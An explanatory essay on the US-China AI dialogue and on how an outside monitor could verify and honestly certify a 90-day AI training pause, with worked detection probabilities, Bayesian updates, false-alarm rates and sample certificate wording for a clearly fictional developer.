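The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, which is a much smaller step than admitting each other's inspectors. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, described this as an agreement to share information on AI dangers and co-ordinate on safety.

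Trump rejected a slowdown as soon as the summit ended. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That remark is close to Daley's warning that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring.

China's position is less clear. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, but his claim about China is unverified. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which doesn't settle whether he would accept a pause or foreign inspectors.

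The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but that no written statement included this. Trump used the trip to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would cover good practice in testing advanced models and warnings of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

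The think tank IFP recommends that the United States also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. The two countries could begin by jointly testing power meters or code-review programs on a neutral cluster. Neither would have to open its laboratories or promise to slow down.

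## A worked certificate for a 90-day pause

No outside monitor appears to have certified a training pause yet. The example below shows what certificate a monitor with partial access could honestly sign. The developer, its buildings and all the findings are fictional.

The developer declares 40 data halls, which are large rooms of servers, with 2,500 H100s in each. It promises to run no training from 1 March to 29 May 2027. That is 90 days, the upper end of the wait Dario Amodei has proposed. It may keep serving customers with finished models. The monitor has three sources of evidence:

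- It may enter ten halls a month, which it draws at random. Inspectors examine every running job with their own equipment.
- It owns power meters on the supply to all 40 halls.
- It receives job logs, which the developer writes.

A monitor could attempt all of this today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the highest proposed level of AI auditing, which includes destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

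### The chance of finding a violation

The parties must first decide how much secret training they want to detect. Suppose they choose 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the 90-day run on 10,000 chips calculated earlier. At 40 per cent of peak speed, one hall can perform about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so the developer would need two halls. The IAEA (1982) similarly assumes in its Safeguards Technical Manual that a cheater will falsify as few items as possible, each by the largest possible amount, because inspectors are then least likely to pick a falsified one.

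Let N be the number of halls, m the number that break the halt and n the number the monitor visits. The monitor can choose its halls in C(N, n) ways, where C(N, n) is the number of different groups of n that one can pick from N. Of these groups, C(N − m, n) contain only compliant halls. If every group is equally likely, the chance of picking at least one violating hall is

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

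With 40 halls, two violations and ten visits, the fraction reduces to (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or 0.56. The first violating hall has a 30 in 40 chance of going unvisited, and if it does, the second has a 29 in 39 chance. The monitor therefore has a 44 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them.

| Violating halls | 10 visits | 20 visits to different halls | Three monthly draws of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
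| 1 | 25% | 50% | 58% |
| 2 | 44% | 76% | 83% |
| 4 | 70% | 95% | 97% |

The last column assumes that the monitor draws from all 40 halls again each month and that the violation lasts all three months. With two violating halls, the chance of missing both every time is 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56, or about 17 per cent. If the training began on 1 March, inspectors would have a 44 per cent chance of finding it in March, a 25 per cent chance of first finding it in April and a 14 per cent chance of first finding it in May. *Interim Inspection* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) judges repeated visits by the expected time to detection, since a violation found in May has already had two months to run.

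Visiting 30 different halls over the three months would raise the chance to 94 per cent if the training stayed where it was. But the developer would know that inspectors would not return to halls they had already visited, and could move the training there. If inspectors instead draw from all the halls each month, any hall could be inspected in any month.

The IAEA commonly plans for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detection, so this monitor falls a little short of the top level. Thirteen visits a month would raise its chance to 91 per cent. The agency calculates sample sizes with an approximate formula. For a 95 per cent chance of detection in a single draw, that formula gives 32 halls and the exact one gives 31. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact method saves at most three samples in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

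More visits help much less when the violation is small. As *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) explains, random audits work well against widespread cheating but poorly against a handful of bad items. A developer willing to settle for half as much secret training could use one hall and would have a 42 per cent chance of escaping all three draws.

### What the 83 per cent assumes

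The developer must not be able to predict the choice of halls, but the monitor can still publish how many visits it will make and how it will draw them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) argues that an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The dates should be random too. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) points out that an operator that can see inspections may time its decisions around them. If inspectors always made their ten visits on the first of the month, the developer could train from the second until the end of the month.

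The developer must also have no useful warning of an inspection. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, although it can make some visits unannounced. A day's notice would ruin an inspection of a data hall, because an operator can stop a training job in seconds. If inspectors entered several halls at once, it would be harder to shift work between them. The monitor could also adopt the IAEA's "mailbox", a secure electronic store, and have the developer deposit each day's log there before it knew which halls inspectors would visit.

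Inspectors must recognise training when they see it. The IAEA and *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a plan for finding nuclear warheads on satellites, both assign a separate probability to recognising a violation. If inspectors recognised training in only 80 per cent of the violating halls they entered, the 83 per cent chance of detection would fall to 74 per cent.

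Finally, inspectors may miss training that isn't running when they visit. A ten-day run in two halls could perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the visits were on random days that month and the run left no traces, inspectors would have only a 16 per cent chance of catching it.

### Updating a suspicion after a clean inspection

Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer is training in two of its declared halls. Inspectors then visit 20 different halls and find nothing. Among 1,000 developers who fit this description, 100 would be cheating and 900 complying. All 900 would pass the inspection, but so would about 24 of the cheats, because 20 visits miss 24 per cent of violations. The government should therefore lower its suspicion to 24 in 924, or 2.6 per cent. In symbols, if p is the suspicion beforehand and q is the chance of missing a violation, Bayes'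 rule gives

new suspicion = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

The formula assumes that a compliant hall always passes. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, make the same assumption for checks that look for an obvious difference in kind rather than a small difference in a measurement. They also consider it as important for inspections to certify lawful behaviour as to catch violations.

After three clean monthly draws, the suspicion would be 1.9 per cent. A more distrustful government that started at 50 per cent would still have a suspicion of 15 per cent. The certificate should therefore report the 83 per cent chance of detection, so that each reader can apply it to their own initial suspicion.

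Suppose the government also sees a 5 per cent chance that the developer is training at an undeclared site. If this suspicion is independent of the one about the declared halls, it stays at 5 per cent after clean visits to those halls, because the visits are equally likely to be clean whether or not the undeclared site exists. The chance of at least one violation then falls from 14.5 to 7.5 per cent after the 20 visits, and most of the remaining doubt concerns the undeclared site. If the government instead believes that a cheat would train in the declared halls or at an undeclared site but never both, the clean visits slightly raise its suspicion of an undeclared site, to 5.4 per cent.

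### Why most alarms will be false

The meters cover every hall every day, which makes 3,600 hall-days over the pause. Suppose training takes place on one hall-day in 1,000, and the meter test catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The test would produce about three true alarms and 36 false ones, so 92 per cent of the alarms would be false.

Computer security has the same problem, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic. Axelsson (1999) showed that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and that a useful one may need a rate of about one in 100,000. In the invented case, a test that caught every violation would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 8 to 9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.15 per cent, the figure Kimpson and colleagues obtained in simulations, would raise that share to 38 per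 cent.

A false alarm usually leads only to a question or a visit, and the monitor can use even a weak alarm to decide where to look. In this example, an alarm raises the chance of training in that hall on that day from 0.1 to 8 per cent. A second alarm the next day would raise it to 89 per cent if the errors were independent, but they often won't be, because a lawful job with a regular rhythm could trigger the test every day.

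*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* warns that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. Waiting for a repeated signal need not mean missing many violations. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* ignores a single suspicious window of readings. It missed none of the hidden training under rules ranging from two suspicious windows in three to five in five.

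### The certificate

Suppose the halt goes smoothly and the monitor signs this certificate on 4 June 2027. At the 0.15 per cent rate, a fully compliant developer would set off about five false alarms in 90 days, so the certificate includes five.

| No. | Statement | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer declared 40 halls and promised to run no training from 1 March to 29 May 2027. | Confirmed observation of the promise only |
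| 2 | Inspectors made 30 random visits to 23 halls and found no job that was changing a model's weights. The other 17 halls received no random visit. Annex A lists each hall, date and time. | Confirmed observation for those halls and times |
| 3 | Guards admitted the inspectors on every visit. | Confirmed observation |
| 4 | The monitor's meters recorded the power supply of all 40 halls without a gap and produced five alarms, listed in Annex B. Inspectors reached each hall within a day and found only inference. | Confirmed observation |
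| 5 | The random visits had an 83 per cent chance of exposing training that occupied two halls for the whole period. This assumes that the developer could not predict the visits and had no warning, and that inspectors recognise training when they see it. | Deduction |
| 6 | A large, undisguised pre-training run in any hall is unlikely, if the meter test works as well in real halls as in simulations. | Deduction |
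| 7 | The developer's logs list only inference. | Unverified claim, except for entries that inspectors checked during visits |
| 8 | The developer says that regular batches of customer requests caused the five alarms. | Unverified claim |
| 9 | The developer says that it has no other halls and rents no chips. | Unverified claim |
| 10 | The monitor does not know whether small or brief training jobs ran between visits, or whether the developer trained at an undeclared site. | Unknown |

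### The same halt with three problems

Now suppose the monitor's recorder fails and there are no readings from any of the 40 meters from 12 to 18 April. On 6 May, guards refuse entry to hall 27, citing a fire-safety test, and let inspectors in the next morning. On 20 May, a company engineer tells the monitor that the company is training a model on rented chips at an undeclared site. The monitor has to rewrite seven of the ten statements.

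| No. | Revised statement | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Inspectors completed 29 random visits to 22 halls and found no job that was changing a model's weights. The other 18 halls received no completed random visit. | Confirmed observation for those halls and times |
| 3 | On 6 May guards refused entry to hall 27, citing a fire-safety test. Inspectors entered on 7 May and found only inference. | Confirmed observation of the refusal and the later visit |
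| 4 | The meters recorded nothing from 12 to 18 April because the monitor's recorder failed. On the other 83 days they produced five alarms. Inspectors reached each hall within a day and found only inference. | Confirmed observation |
| 5 | The completed visits had an 81 per cent chance of exposing training in two halls throughout the period, on the earlier assumptions and if the refusal was unrelated to training. | Deduction |
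| 6 | A large, undisguised pre-training run is unlikely on the 83 days with meter readings, if the test works as well as in simulations. | Deduction |
| 9 | The developer says that it has no other halls and rents no chips. An engineer at the company says that it is training on rented chips elsewhere. | Two conflicting unverified claims |
| 10 | The monitor also does not know what ran in hall 27 on 6 May, how much power the halls used during the outage, or whether the engineer is right. | Unknown |

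The outage is serious because the site is so large. In one week, half the chips could perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP while the other half served customers. Inspectors still visited during the outage, but a small violation was much more likely to escape them than a large one. Inspectors entering three random halls that week would have had an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one that was training if 20 were, but only a 15 per cent chance if two were.

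The refusal lowers the calculated chance of detection by only two percentage points. This understates its importance, because the 81 per cent figure is calculated as if the visit to hall 27 had been lost by accident. A developer with something to hide would refuse entry to the halls where it was training. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* handles the equivalent problem with records by allowing an auditor to count a selected item as a failure if the owner can't produce it. The IAEA similarly lists being denied access it has a right to as a possible anomaly. The visit on 7 May helps, but the developer had a night to stop a job and remove its files.

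The engineer's report changes the estimated probability that an undeclared site exists, which the inspections could not do. If such a report is ten times as likely when there is an undeclared site as when there isn't, the probability rises from 5 per cent to 34 per cent. The factor of ten is a judgement about the source, so the certificate should state what the engineer said and omit the 34 per cent figure.

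### A wording that claims too much

A press office might reduce the second certificate to this:

> Independent monitors have verified that the developer halted all AI training for 90 days. Inspectors found no violations, and continuous power monitoring confirmed compliance.

The opening sentence presents the developer's promise as a finding and extends it to places nobody inspected. "Found no violations" is true of the halls inspectors entered, but it omits the refusal and the 18 halls where inspectors completed no random visit. The monitoring was not continuous, and the absence of a meter alarm can't confirm compliance because small or disguised training may not trigger one.

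Since most readers will see only a sentence or two, the monitor should write its own summary:

> Inspectors found no training on 29 random visits to declared halls. Guards refused one visit, the meters failed for a week, and a report of training at an undeclared site remains unresolved.

Like the IAEA's statements on Iran, this says what the monitor could not establish without accusing the developer of a violation.

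### Who receives the reports, and when

The IAEA usually sends a state the results of an inspection within 60 days and treats them as preliminary, because its evaluation may not be finished. On that schedule, the results of a visit on 1 April might arrive on 31 May, two days after the pause ended. For a 90-day pause, the monitor should send a short statement every week, a full certificate after each monthly draw, and a final certificate within a week of the end.

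All parties to the pause should receive the full certificate at the same time as the developer. The public version can leave out technical secrets and anything that might identify the engineer, but should keep every refusal, gap and unknown. The developer may point out factual errors before publication, but it should have only a day to do so and no veto.

Some events can't wait for the weekly statement.

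| Event | Immediate response | If the problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| One meter alarm | Ask for that hall's log and watch for a repeat | Visit within 24 hours if the alarm recurs on either of the next two days |
| Meter outage of more than an hour | Tell all parties the same day and visit random halls among those affected | Keep making extra visits until the meters work |
| Refused visit | Tell all parties within 24 hours and try again the next day | Report a second refusal as a breach |
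| Credible tip | Visit the declared hall without notice, or request access to the undeclared site | Seek supplier and electricity records, and report any refusal |
| Confirmed training job | Report the breach at once and secure the logs and saved weights | Inspect more halls to establish its extent |

The follow-up visits should be in addition to the ten random ones. Otherwise the developer could set off false alarms in harmless halls to use up the monitor's allowance of visits. The last row follows the IAEA's 1982 manual, under which a single defective item counts as detection. An inspector can therefore report a breach after finding one training job, but needs a larger sample to estimate how many halls were involved.

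The monitor also needs a fixed procedure for correcting errors. IAEA rules require every correction in a state's nuclear accounts to identify the entry it corrects. The monitor should likewise keep the original certificate public and issue a dated correction with the statement's number, the old and new wording, and the reason. It should also recheck every deduction that relied on the mistake. Suppose that, after the smooth halt, the monitor discovers that the developer saw April's list of halls in advance. The inspectors' observations from April are still true, but those visits no longer count towards the chance of detection. Because only the March and May visits still count, the monitor would have to correct the 83 per cent in statement 5 to 69 per cent.
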